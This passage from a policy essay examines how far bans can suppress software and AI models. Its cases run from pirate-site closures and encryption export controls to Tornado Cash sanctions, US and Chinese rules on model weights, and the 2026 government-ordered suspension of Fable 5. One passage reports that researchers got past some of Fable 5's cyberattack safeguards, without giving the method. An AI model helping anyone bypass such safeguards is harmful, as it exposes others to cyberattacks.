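Over the next six months, an older rival, a new site called kinoX.to and a group of 17 smaller sites each took about a third of the market. Repeating the operation would then have required closing several sites. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert called the decline in piracy "short-lived" in an earlier working paper.

The publicity also seems to have led more people to pirate sites. Germans who had never used kino.to but clicked on news about its closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35%. Most of this increase followed articles that named alternative sites or suggested that viewers had no reason to fear prosecution. People who chose to read such articles may already have been curious about piracy, so the articles may not have caused the whole increase. Still, an official who announces the removal of a banned AI model could easily increase interest in it.

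A more recent study, *From Bootleg to Binge* (Danaher, Hersh and Smith, 2025), falls between these two. It examines the November 2015 closure of MegafilmesHD, a Brazilian site with a reported 60 million visits a month. According to TorrentFreak's *Major Pirate Site Shutdown Boosted Visits to other Pirate Sites (and Netflix)* (2026), former users made 20% more visits to other pirate sites and spent 61% more time there. They also made 6% more visits to Netflix, and heavy users of the closed site were more likely to take out a new subscription. Students and unemployed people were less likely to subscribe, probably because of the price. The 20% rise covers only visits to other pirate sites, so it doesn't show whether total piracy rose or fell after the closure.

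### Blocking one site or many

*Baywatch* (2014), by Leenheer, van der Ham and colleagues, studied what happened after Dutch courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay. The researchers surveyed consumers and monitored file-sharing over BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another. A small group said they had cut back or stopped, but the share of the Dutch population that downloaded from illegal sources didn't fall. Joost Poort, one of the researchers, told TorrentFreak (2014) that getting round the block took no more knowledge than downloading illegally.

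British courts ordered a similar block of The Pirate Bay in 2012, then blocks of 19 more sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014. Danaher and colleagues studied all three rounds of blocking. The orders covered providers with 98% of the market, which left no unaffected group of British users to compare against. The researchers instead compared frequent users of the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never used them, since any effect of the blocks should have been larger among the frequent users.

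Blocking The Pirate Bay led users to other pirate sites and VPNs but didn't increase their use of legal services. Among the site's heaviest users, monthly visits to it fell from 231 per person to 12, while visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103. That rise offset only a small part of the fall, although visits are only a rough measure of downloading. When courts blocked 19 sites, and again when they blocked 53, piracy fell overall and affected users used paid streaming 7–12% more.

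The averages behind the 2014 result make it hard to say how widely the effect was shared. The heaviest users of the 53 blocked sites cut their visits to unblocked pirate sites from 179 a month to 62, and their visits to paid services rose from 1.0 to 3.2. But this group included only 122 of the 24,620 people in the panel. People who had visited the blocked sites between 5 and 50 times a month increased their visits to paid services by less than people who had hardly used those sites. These averages don't refute the 7–12% figure, because it comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between individuals, which simple averages don't.

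TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds* notes that the research group behind the British studies worked independently but received sizable gifts from the Motion Picture Association. The same programme at Carnegie Mellon University produced the Megaupload and MegafilmesHD papers. Other researchers conducted the Dutch and German studies, which found little or no benefit to copyright owners. The difference in results between this group and the others is a reason to want replications, though differences between the enforcement actions could also explain it.

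### Why the results differ

Danaher and colleagues think it matters whether enforcers remove the files or only close one route to them. When Megaupload's servers went offline, links on other sites to its files stopped working. Kino.to offered about 1.3 million links, but less than 1% led to storage sites that its owners controlled, so almost all the files were still online after the raid. A new site could replace Kino.to without uploading the films again.

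Blocking dozens of sites can make piracy inconvenient even though the files stay online. Someone who loses one site probably knows another, but someone who loses every familiar site has to find a new one, learn how it works and risk downloading malware. A paid subscription may then look like less trouble.

Legal services were also improving during these years. Netflix opened in Britain in January 2012, four months before providers blocked The Pirate Bay, and by the end of 2014 many more people were using paid streaming. Better legal alternatives, as well as the larger number of blocked sites, may therefore partly explain why the British results differed. Comparing heavy and light users within each year doesn't separate the two explanations, because heavy users who lost their sites in 2014 had better legal alternatives than those who lost The Pirate Bay in 2012. Germans in 2011 couldn't yet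 buy the flat-rate subscriptions that were popular in America, and digital services had less than 4% of the home video market. Quintais and Poort (2019) go further in *The Decline of Online Piracy*, arguing that markets, rather than enforcement, reduce infringement.

Someone who used a banned AI model for ordinary work could probably switch to a lawful one with little regret, but someone who wanted it for tasks that lawful models refuse would have no lawful alternative.

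These economists measured visits, sales and survey answers. None of them tried to count the surviving copies, so we can learn about suppression from their results but almost nothing about eradication. The results may also overstate how well a ban would suppress an AI model. Film fans have to return to a site whenever they want something new, so a block inconveniences them repeatedly, whereas someone who has downloaded a model's weights doesn't need the host again.

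### A program and a number

Film companies have also tried to ban the tools for breaking copy protection. They encrypted DVDs with a system called CSS, but in 1999 a small program that removed the encryption, DeCSS, appeared online. In *Universal v. Corley*, film studios sued the publisher of the hacker magazine *2600* under a part of the DMCA that forbids the distribution of such tools. In 2000 a trial court ordered him not to post DeCSS or knowingly link to sites that offered it. An appeals court upheld the order in 2001, although it accepted that computer code is a form of speech. The order stopped only one publisher, and in 2002 Biddle and colleagues cited DeCSS as a tool that had "spread uncontrolled around the world", on websites, in newsgroups and even on T-shirts.

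The DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed CSS, tried trade secret law instead and sued Andrew Bunner and many others who had posted DeCSS. It won a preliminary injunction, but a California appeals court overturned it in 2004. So many people had copied DeCSS by the time of the injunction that CSS was probably no longer a secret, and trade secret law doesn't protect information that everyone can find. Widespread copying doesn't weaken a copyright owner's legal claim in this way, because a work remains under copyright however many people copy it.

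The film industry still benefited from the law. As Biddle and colleagues acknowledge, DVDs sold far better than the industry had hoped, despite the broken encryption. Companies that wanted to sell DVD-copying software to the general public were easy to find and sue, and one of them, 321 Studios, closed in 2004 after losing in court. Hobbyists could get DeCSS without much trouble, but ordinary customers couldn't expect to find an equivalent in a large shop. Lessig describes much the same division for encryption software.

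AACS, the encryption system for the next generation of discs, allowed its licensors to replace a leaked key. In February 2007 a hobbyist published a 16-byte key, just 32 characters when written out, that could unlock the discs then on sale. The licensing body sent takedown notices in April. On 1 May the news-sharing site Digg removed posts containing the key, but angry users reposted it so many times that Digg stopped removing it the same day. Google's count of pages with the key, a rough measure, reportedly rose from under 10,000 to almost 300,000 overnight. The licensors changed the key for new discs, but hobbyists found the replacement before those discs went on sale.

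Most people who reposted the key had probably never wanted to decrypt a disc. They were protesting, and reposting it took a few seconds. A protest of that kind would be much harder to organise with a 140-gigabyte model, which is almost nine billion times as large as the key, although people could easily repost links to the model.

### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 the AI company Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, a program that people install on their own computers to write software with the help of Anthropic's Claude models. According to the security company Trend Micro, the leak was due to a packaging error that included a file from which anyone could recover the original code. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, puts the total at 512,000 lines. The leak didn't include any model's weights, so it didn't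 enable anyone to run Claude without Anthropic.

Anthropic withdrew the release and sent GitHub a takedown notice the same day. It had sent one in March 2025 about an early version of Claude Code, and had to revise it after GitHub asked for changes. According to Ars Technica, the 2026 notice listed one repository (a project's folder of code) and nearly 100 forks, which are other users' copies that GitHub keeps linked to the original. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories, explaining that Anthropic had alleged that all or most of the forks infringed to the same extent as the original. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* describes a more cautious practice. When a notice leaves some forks out, GitHub separates them from the rest to avoid disabling them needlessly.

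Many of the disabled repositories were legitimate copies of code that Anthropic had made public. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that one developer, known as Theo, lost a fork that contained none of the leaked code. Anthropic then retracted part of the notice and limited it to one repository and 96 forks, according to PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. Those 97 repositories are about 1.2% of the widely reported 8,100 that GitHub had disabled. The 8,100 figure is therefore a poor measure of how much leaked code disappeared, and nobody has published a count of the disabled repositories that contained it.

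The blog post *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* (wshoffner.dev) says that people also archived the code on decentralised platforms that don't respond to takedown notices, and that a developer named Sigrid Jin quickly rewrote the core of the program. Copyright protects how code is written but not what it does, so Anthropic might have no claim against a sufficiently independent rewrite. A blog is weak evidence for the details, but Ars Technica also judged that Anthropic faced an "extreme uphill battle" in limiting the spread.

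The notices may still have been worth sending. An established software company is unlikely to build a product on code that Anthropic openly claims, and casual readers will find fewer copies on the first site they would check.

A government that wanted to ban an open-weight model couldn't simply use the same procedure. GitHub accepts these notices only from the copyright owner or someone acting for the owner. The developer of an open-weight model has usually given the public permission to copy it, so the government would need another legal basis to order hosting sites to remove it.

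## Laws against publishing code, from encryption to model weights

By the time a published file is taken down, other people may have copies that takedown notices can't reach. A government can keep every copy from the public only if it acts before publication, usually by requiring developers to get permission to publish or export. The United States tried this with encryption software until about 2000, and issued a narrower rule for AI models in 2025. China proposed its own controls in October 2026.

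### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996, American law listed encryption software as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles, and exporting it required a licence from the State Department. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home. The government restricted exports because it wanted its intelligence agencies to keep reading foreign communications.

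The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of the key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. From 1992 the US government quickly approved exports of mass-market programs with 40-bit keys, so Netscape made one version of its web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for most of the world. There are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 40-bit keys, and trying every 128-bit key would take 2^88, or about 3 × 10^26, times as long as trying all of those. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found the key to a 40-bit Netscape session in eight days using about 120 workstations.

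Stronger encryption software had already left the United States. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote a free program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) for encrypting email and files. He gave it to friends, one of them posted it online, and people abroad soon had copies. In 1993 the Customs Service began investigating whether this was an unlicensed export. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or giving a reason. By then a programmer in Norway was maintaining an international version, so convicting Zimmermann would not have removed the program from anyone's computer.

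The controls didn't cover books. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a textbook that contained the source code of several encryption programs, but not a floppy disk with the same code. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book the following year. In 1997 the company that Zimmermann had founded printed a later version on more than 6,000 pages, which people carried to Europe. More than 70 volunteers there spent over 1,000 hours scanning the pages and correcting the errors, and produced a working program without violating the export controls.

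Officials made an exception for books because American courts are most suspicious of restrictions that require permission before publication, known as prior restraints. Justice Department lawyers had warned in 1978 that licensing the disclosure of cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional. So the government tried to control the software without controlling the ideas, even though the same text could be software and also express ideas.

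### Bernstein, Junger and the end of most controls

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. A district judge held in 1996 that source code is speech. In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one and struck down the licensing system as a prior restraint. The panel objected that officials had too much discretion and no firm deadline, and that an applicant couldn't get a refusal reviewed in court.

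That famous opinion isn't binding precedent, because the appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case before more judges. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and a judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course. In April 2000 another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment's protection of speech covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that code also makes computers do things, and that a government can regulate this function more easily than opinions. It sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new rules. So neither lawsuit produced a final appellate judgment against the controls, although both put pressure on the government.

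Software companies put more pressure on the government, complaining that export controls were making them lose sales to foreign competitors. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Under the rules of January 2000, companies could export retail encryption with keys of any length to most of the world after a single government review. People who published source code freely only had to tell the government where it was.

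The controls lasted long enough to affect ordinary users. Anyone abroad who cared about privacy could install PGP, but most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, which for about five years was often 40-bit. This fits Lessig's judgment that the rules held back commercial software. But the rules failed to keep strong encryption from people determined to have it, including criminals and foreign governments, who were presumably among the most important targets. Only the intelligence agencies could say how much they learned from the weakly encrypted traffic.

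The export rule also left Americans less secure. In 2015, 15 years after the government repealed it, researchers found that many websites and browsers still supported the weak encryption settings created to comply with it, and that an attacker could trick them into using keys weak enough to break.

### Tornado Cash

Sanctions, by contrast, forbid people to use a program or deal with its makers after it is public. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of programs on Ethereum, which is a public ledger of payments that thousands of computers maintain.

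Ethereum payments are public, but Tornado Cash hides the link between sender and recipient. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a common pool and later withdraws it to a new address by proving that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which. If 100 people have deposits in the pool, an observer who knows nothing else has a 1 in 100 chance of matching a withdrawal to the right depositor. If only 10 remain, the chance rises to 1 in 10, so the program protects each user less when others leave.

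In 2020 the developers of Tornado Cash gave up their power to change its core programs. After that nobody could alter the programs or shut them down, and they would run as long as Ethereum did. The Treasury said criminals had used Tornado Cash to launder money, including more than $455 million stolen by Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Its sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use the programs for any purpose.

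GitHub immediately removed the source code and suspended the developers' accounts. It restored the code in September, after the Treasury explained that Americans could still publish and discuss it. The analytics company Chainalysis found that deposits fell 68% in the 30 days after the announcement, and economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found an immediate and lasting effect on transaction volume. But Flipside Crypto, another data company, counted roughly $1.9 billion of deposits in the first half of 2024, more than in all of 2023.

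Some of the businesses that assemble Ethereum's transactions into blocks refused to include any from Tornado Cash. At the peak in November 2022, almost four-fifths of new blocks came through services that had promised to exclude them. Even exclusion from 80% of blocks delays a transaction by only about a minute, because it waits five blocks on average and Ethereum adds one every 12 seconds. The refusals would have been a serious obstacle if each user had depended on one particular business, but any willing business could include transactions from every user.

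Lazarus moved to other cryptocurrency mixers, including Sinbad. Sinbad had operators and a website that police could take over, and American authorities seized it in November 2023. The following March, the analytics company Elliptic reported that Lazarus was using Tornado Cash again. The sanctions had driven many lawful users away from Tornado Cash, but the hackers they targeted could still return to it when they had no better option.

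Six Tornado Cash users sued, with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and in November 2024 an appeals court ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions statute lets the government block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The court held that Tornado Cash's unalterable programs weren't property because nobody could own them or exclude anyone from using them, and it noted that North Korean hackers could still use them despite the sanctions. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. The ruling interpreted one statute, which Congress remains free to rewrite. Developers that release a model's weights often keep some legal rights in them, so a court might treat a model differently.

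Governments found it easier to prosecute the developers of Tornado Cash than to stop the program. A Dutch court sentenced one developer, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months in prison for money laundering in May 2024. American prosecutors charged another, Roman Storm, with conspiracy to launder money, to violate sanctions and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Storm argued that the case punished him for writing code, but the judge refused to dismiss it, reasoning that what a program does is not speech. In August 2025 a jury convicted him on the money-transmitting charge and couldn't agree on the other two. Two weeks later a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent was not a crime, and in September Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. Prosecutors had accused him of much more than publishing source code, including running a website for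 the service and profiting from it, so the verdict is weak evidence about what would happen to someone who only posted a file.

Similar sanctions on an AI model would probably drive off businesses just as quickly. They would inconvenience people who kept using it less, because a model works equally well with one user or a million. Their effect would also be harder to evaluate, because no public ledger records the use of a downloaded model.

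### The American rule on model weights

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, created the first export classification for AI model weights, ECCN 4E091. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights to much of the world.

BIS exempted any weights that a developer had published, reasoning that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight one, because someone who could download a better model for free would have no reason to obtain a worse one illegally. This second exemption would have covered more closed models each time a developer published a stronger open-weight model.

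A company could therefore have needed a licence to send its weights privately to one foreign customer, but not to post the same weights for the whole world. The rule wasn't designed to stop companies from publishing. The difference looks as odd as the exception for books, but it makes sense if the aim was to stop foreign governments from acquiring models that American companies were trying to keep secret.

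There is no evidence of how well the classification would have worked, because BIS announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the wider rule containing it. The rule stayed on the books, although people often describe it as having ended then. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the formal repeal came on 19 November 2026, in a new rule that removed ECCN 4E091 and tightened controls on chips. The Commerce Department still sought to control some access to models, and in June 2026 it had directed Anthropic to restrict access to one called Fable 5.

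### China's Announcement 48

China moved in the other direction on 16 October 2026, when its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, opened a public consultation on the additions until 15 November. Although the additions were still only proposed, the announcement required exporters to register any export of the listed technologies, including exports already under way, from the day of publication until the revised catalogue takes effect.

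The thresholds are in an annex. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, a licence would be necessary to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least two trillion parameters (roughly, weights);
- it ranks among the world's top ten.

*技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, also treats the conditions as alternatives. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10^26 FLOP, and that the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that. On those estimates, the control would have covered nothing if a model had to meet all three conditions. But four Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and ERNIE 5.0, had passed two trillion parameters.

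The ranking condition could cover many more models. The draft doesn't name an official ranking, and it counts overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency and usage. A fairly weak model could therefore qualify because it was popular. As ChinaTalk points out, developers can design a model with slightly fewer than two trillion parameters, but they can't fully control its ranking.

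"Core technology" includes weights, source code, architecture and training methods. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, lists separate entries based on training data. China would prohibit the export of models offered as services if they were trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", and would require a licence for those trained on "important data", with some exceptions. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that these entries could restrict the export of a model even if none of the data left China.

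Under the draft, a restricted model would be treated differently depending on how it reached foreign users, according to the ministry's answers to questions reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Answers over a network, through an app or an API (a connection for other programs) | No export licence |
| Weights or methods already public | Outside the controls |
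| First open release of the weights | Automatic permit |
| Running the model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic permit available |
| Running it on other infrastructure abroad | Ordinary licence |

Like ECCN 4E091, the draft thus treats controlling published weights as pointless. But ECCN 4E091 left first publication entirely free, while the draft would require a Chinese developer to get a permit, which the ministry promises to grant more or less on filing. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute questioned what this would mean in practice. If officials always approve, the permit is a notification scheme, much like the American rule for encryption source code after 2000, but they would have a procedure to use if they later wanted to refuse.

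A proposal to control future releases may also lead some developers to publish before the rules take effect, because weights that are already public stay exempt.

Early evidence suggests the interim system allows releases. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading developers, had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). Those running the account had an obvious interest in reassuring the industry. ChinaTalk knew of no DeepSeek model with two trillion parameters, so the company may have registered because of the ranking condition or out of caution. Exporters must judge for themselves whether the requirement applies.

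The consultation closed on 15 November, with no sign of a final catalogue in the following weeks. Akin's note, posted on 20 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, both still described a proposal. But both also treat the consultation as open, so they were probably written before it closed and are weak evidence that nothing had changed.

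It is also too early to blame the draft for delays. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, postponed GLM-5.5, which has about three trillion parameters and would meet the size condition. Sources quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributed the delay partly to American companies' defences against distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and said new American limits on computing power could prolong it.

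### Whether weights are speech

A licensing rule like China's would face a constitutional challenge in the United States. The encryption cases concerned source code, which programmers write and read. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights are different because they function mainly as instructions for machines. Nobody writes them number by number, and a person who looked through billions of them would learn almost nothing. On this view, posting weights means distributing a working tool, even if the paper describing the tool is speech.

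Lawfare, the online publication that carried Rozenshtein's argument, has also carried the opposing one, that language models have a strong claim to be treated as pure speech because they are models of expressive activity. A court that accepted this would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and choose a narrow means of serving it. On this view, lawmakers could still regulate AI systems, but they would have to be much more careful about exactly what they restricted.

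It seems to me a weakness of this argument that it moves from what a model produces to what its weights are.

One argument against treating model weights as speech is that a printing press also produces speech, yet the law can treat it as a machine. The counterargument is that weights encode patterns from an enormous body of human writing, whereas a press contains none of what it prints. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* questions whether a chatbot's outputs are speech. It argues that they are hard to understand as messages from one human to another, since the chatbot's makers may disagree with them and can't predict them. But it accepts that some laws on weights or outputs could be unconstitutional.

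No appellate court has decided whether model weights are speech, and the answer may matter less than either side suggests. *Junger* treated source code as speech but still allowed the government to regulate its function, and the court in the DeCSS case upheld an order against posting the program. Both courts used the more lenient First Amendment test, which requires an important government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and a rule that doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. A ban on releasing models that had shown a specific dangerous ability might pass this test, and would be easier to defend than a ban on all large open-weight models.

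Advance licensing raises the further problem of prior restraint. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights, yet still considers whether limits on open release could be a prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion suggests that these protections might include clear criteria, a firm deadline and prompt review by a court. They would be a small burden on a government with good reasons for refusing a licence, and would keep the whole system from being struck down if a court later decided that weights are speech.

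### Encryption or centrifuges

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that export controls work reasonably well on physical goods but failed on encryption because people could copy the code. It argues that open weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges", the machines that enrich uranium, and that governments should therefore act on hardware.

The comparison is sound for weights that are already public, since people can copy them much as they copied PGP. Weights may even be harder to suppress. Two people need compatible software to exchange encrypted messages, which gave the companies behind popular browsers a great deal of influence, but someone with a model's weights can use them even if nobody else uses the same model.

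The comparison is much weaker before a model is released. Zimmermann wrote PGP largely on his own, and the mathematics behind it had been in print since the 1970s, so a competent programmer abroad could write an equivalent program. Readers of a paper describing a leading AI model could not produce the weights without the data and the compute, which few organisations have. In that respect, training such a model is more like building centrifuges. Printing the weights in books would not help an exporter much, because at 3,000 characters a page and six bits a character, a 140-gigabyte model would fill about 62 million pages.

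Centrifuges also have their reputation partly because they are hard to make. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later supplied designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The designs were easy to copy, but the buyers still had to obtain special materials and build the machines, whereas someone who copies a model's weights already has the finished product.

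The encryption case is a strong argument against trying to recall published weights but a weak one against controlling their first release. A government that tried to control first releases would still need other governments to do the same, because one foreign release of a comparable model could defeat its rule.

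## Orders to withdraw or delete a model when its holders are known

A government that wants a closed model out of use can order the developer and the few cloud companies that hold the weights to withdraw it. This ends public access but lets the developer keep the weights and restore the service later. The government can also order them to delete the weights, which is eradication on a small scale. The US government has issued both kinds of order.

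### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

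The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). So it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Americans lost access even though the order didn't cover them, much as CompuServe's customers worldwide lost discussion groups because of German law.

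On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not exempt Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. In mid-July, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions, according to the National Law Review.

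Anthropic made several changes to get the models back. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says this blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) adds that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship. A future order against foreign users might therefore not require shutting the models down for everyone.

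The order ended access far more effectively than any of the campaigns against malware or pirated films. A single letter to one company was enough to remove a model that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

It is much less clear that the order made anyone safer. Anthropic says several less capable models found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's tests. One was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of downloadable models. If Anthropic is right, attackers lost very little when Fable 5 went offline. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the danger as far more serious. Outsiders couldn't check either account because the letter gave no details of the security concern.

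Users could also turn to a model that an order to its developer could not shut down. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights and advertised that customers could run it on their own hardware. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) call this a response to the order. The advertising may well have been, but training such a model takes longer than a day. American government evaluators judged GLM-5.2 about equal to a US model released roughly six months earlier, so it was a weaker substitute, though probably good enough for many users.

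### Whether using a model is an export

American export rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. But someone in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, while the weights stay on the server. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that what crosses the border is "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

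The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about specific customers. The article calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

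The letter cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It also cited a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second basis odd for an order that covered foreign nationals of every country.

There are good reasons to doubt that the department had this authority. Its export bureau, BIS, said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In 2016 BIS said that potential access to technology is not a "release", because it doesn't reveal the technology. Users of Fable 5 never see the weights. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to give BIS power over remote access, according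 to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would probably have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

The government could reply that access gives away part of the technology, because a foreign company can use the answers for distillation. Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough to make access a controlled release. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a processor runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If object code is excluded even though it can be reverse engineered, a chatbot's answers probably don't become a controlled release just because they can be used for distillation.

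*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests a narrower theory. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. An answer that explained how to build such a tool might therefore itself be an export. This theory would support an order to block dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would also have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work.

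No court had settled the matter when the department lifted the controls. Anthropic cooperated rather than sue. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, a week before it got the model back. BIS has since claimed more authority over remote access in a November 2026 rule on advanced chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had advised earlier that supplying computing capacity was outside its rules. The older opinions are therefore a poor guide to what BIS will do next, though a court might still agree with them.

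### A power without a standard

Rozenshtein thinks the department had at least a plausible legal framework. He mainly objects that nothing determines when it may use the power. He calls the order a "standardless export letter" based on disputed facts, sent to a company that was already fighting the Pentagon in court. He argues that if officials want to switch leading models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the procedure.

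According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law didn't require them to. He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary testing scheme the president set up in June. The scheme is therefore less voluntary than it looks, because a developer that declines to take part can't know what would prompt a letter.

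Officials may have a reasonable case for acting quickly. A public rule takes months to make, and a model that really did help strangers break into power stations could do serious damage in the meantime. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it follows a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Congress could provide for both speed and a fair process by allowing an emergency order that expires after, say, 14 days unless the government shows its evidence to a judge.

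Standards matter more for these orders than for most takedowns, because customers of a closed model cannot get around a wrong order. When a court wrongly blocks a website, people who want the site can usually get around the block until someone corrects the mistake.

### What a company must destroy

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has ordered companies to destroy models trained on improperly obtained data. It first did so in 2019, in its case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. Wilf-Townsend (2025) explains in *The Deletion Remedy* that the FTC orders this because a company that deletes only the data can keep profiting from a model trained on it.

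| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Its photo app misled users about face recognition and kept photos after people deactivated their accounts | Those photos, face data from users who hadn't consented, and face recognition models developed with users' photos |
| WW and Kurbo (2022) | Their weight-loss app collected children's data without proper parental consent | The unlawfully collected data and any models or algorithms developed with it |
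| Rite Aid (2023) | Its shops used face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as likely thieves | The images and any models or algorithms derived from them |

The FTC mostly relies on companies to report their own compliance. Everalbum had 90 days to delete its models and then had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Companies under these orders must also keep records and answer the agency's questions, and face heavy fines if they break the terms. But the FTC doesn't routinely search a company's backups, and no search could prove that a former engineer hadn't kept a copy. The threat of punishment probably works well on an established business, which has much to lose and many employees who might report it, but would work less well on a small firm that was about to close.

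Copies held by other companies need separate treatment. The FTC required Rite Aid to tell third parties to delete the images they had received and anything developed from them. A company can do this when it knows whom it supplied.

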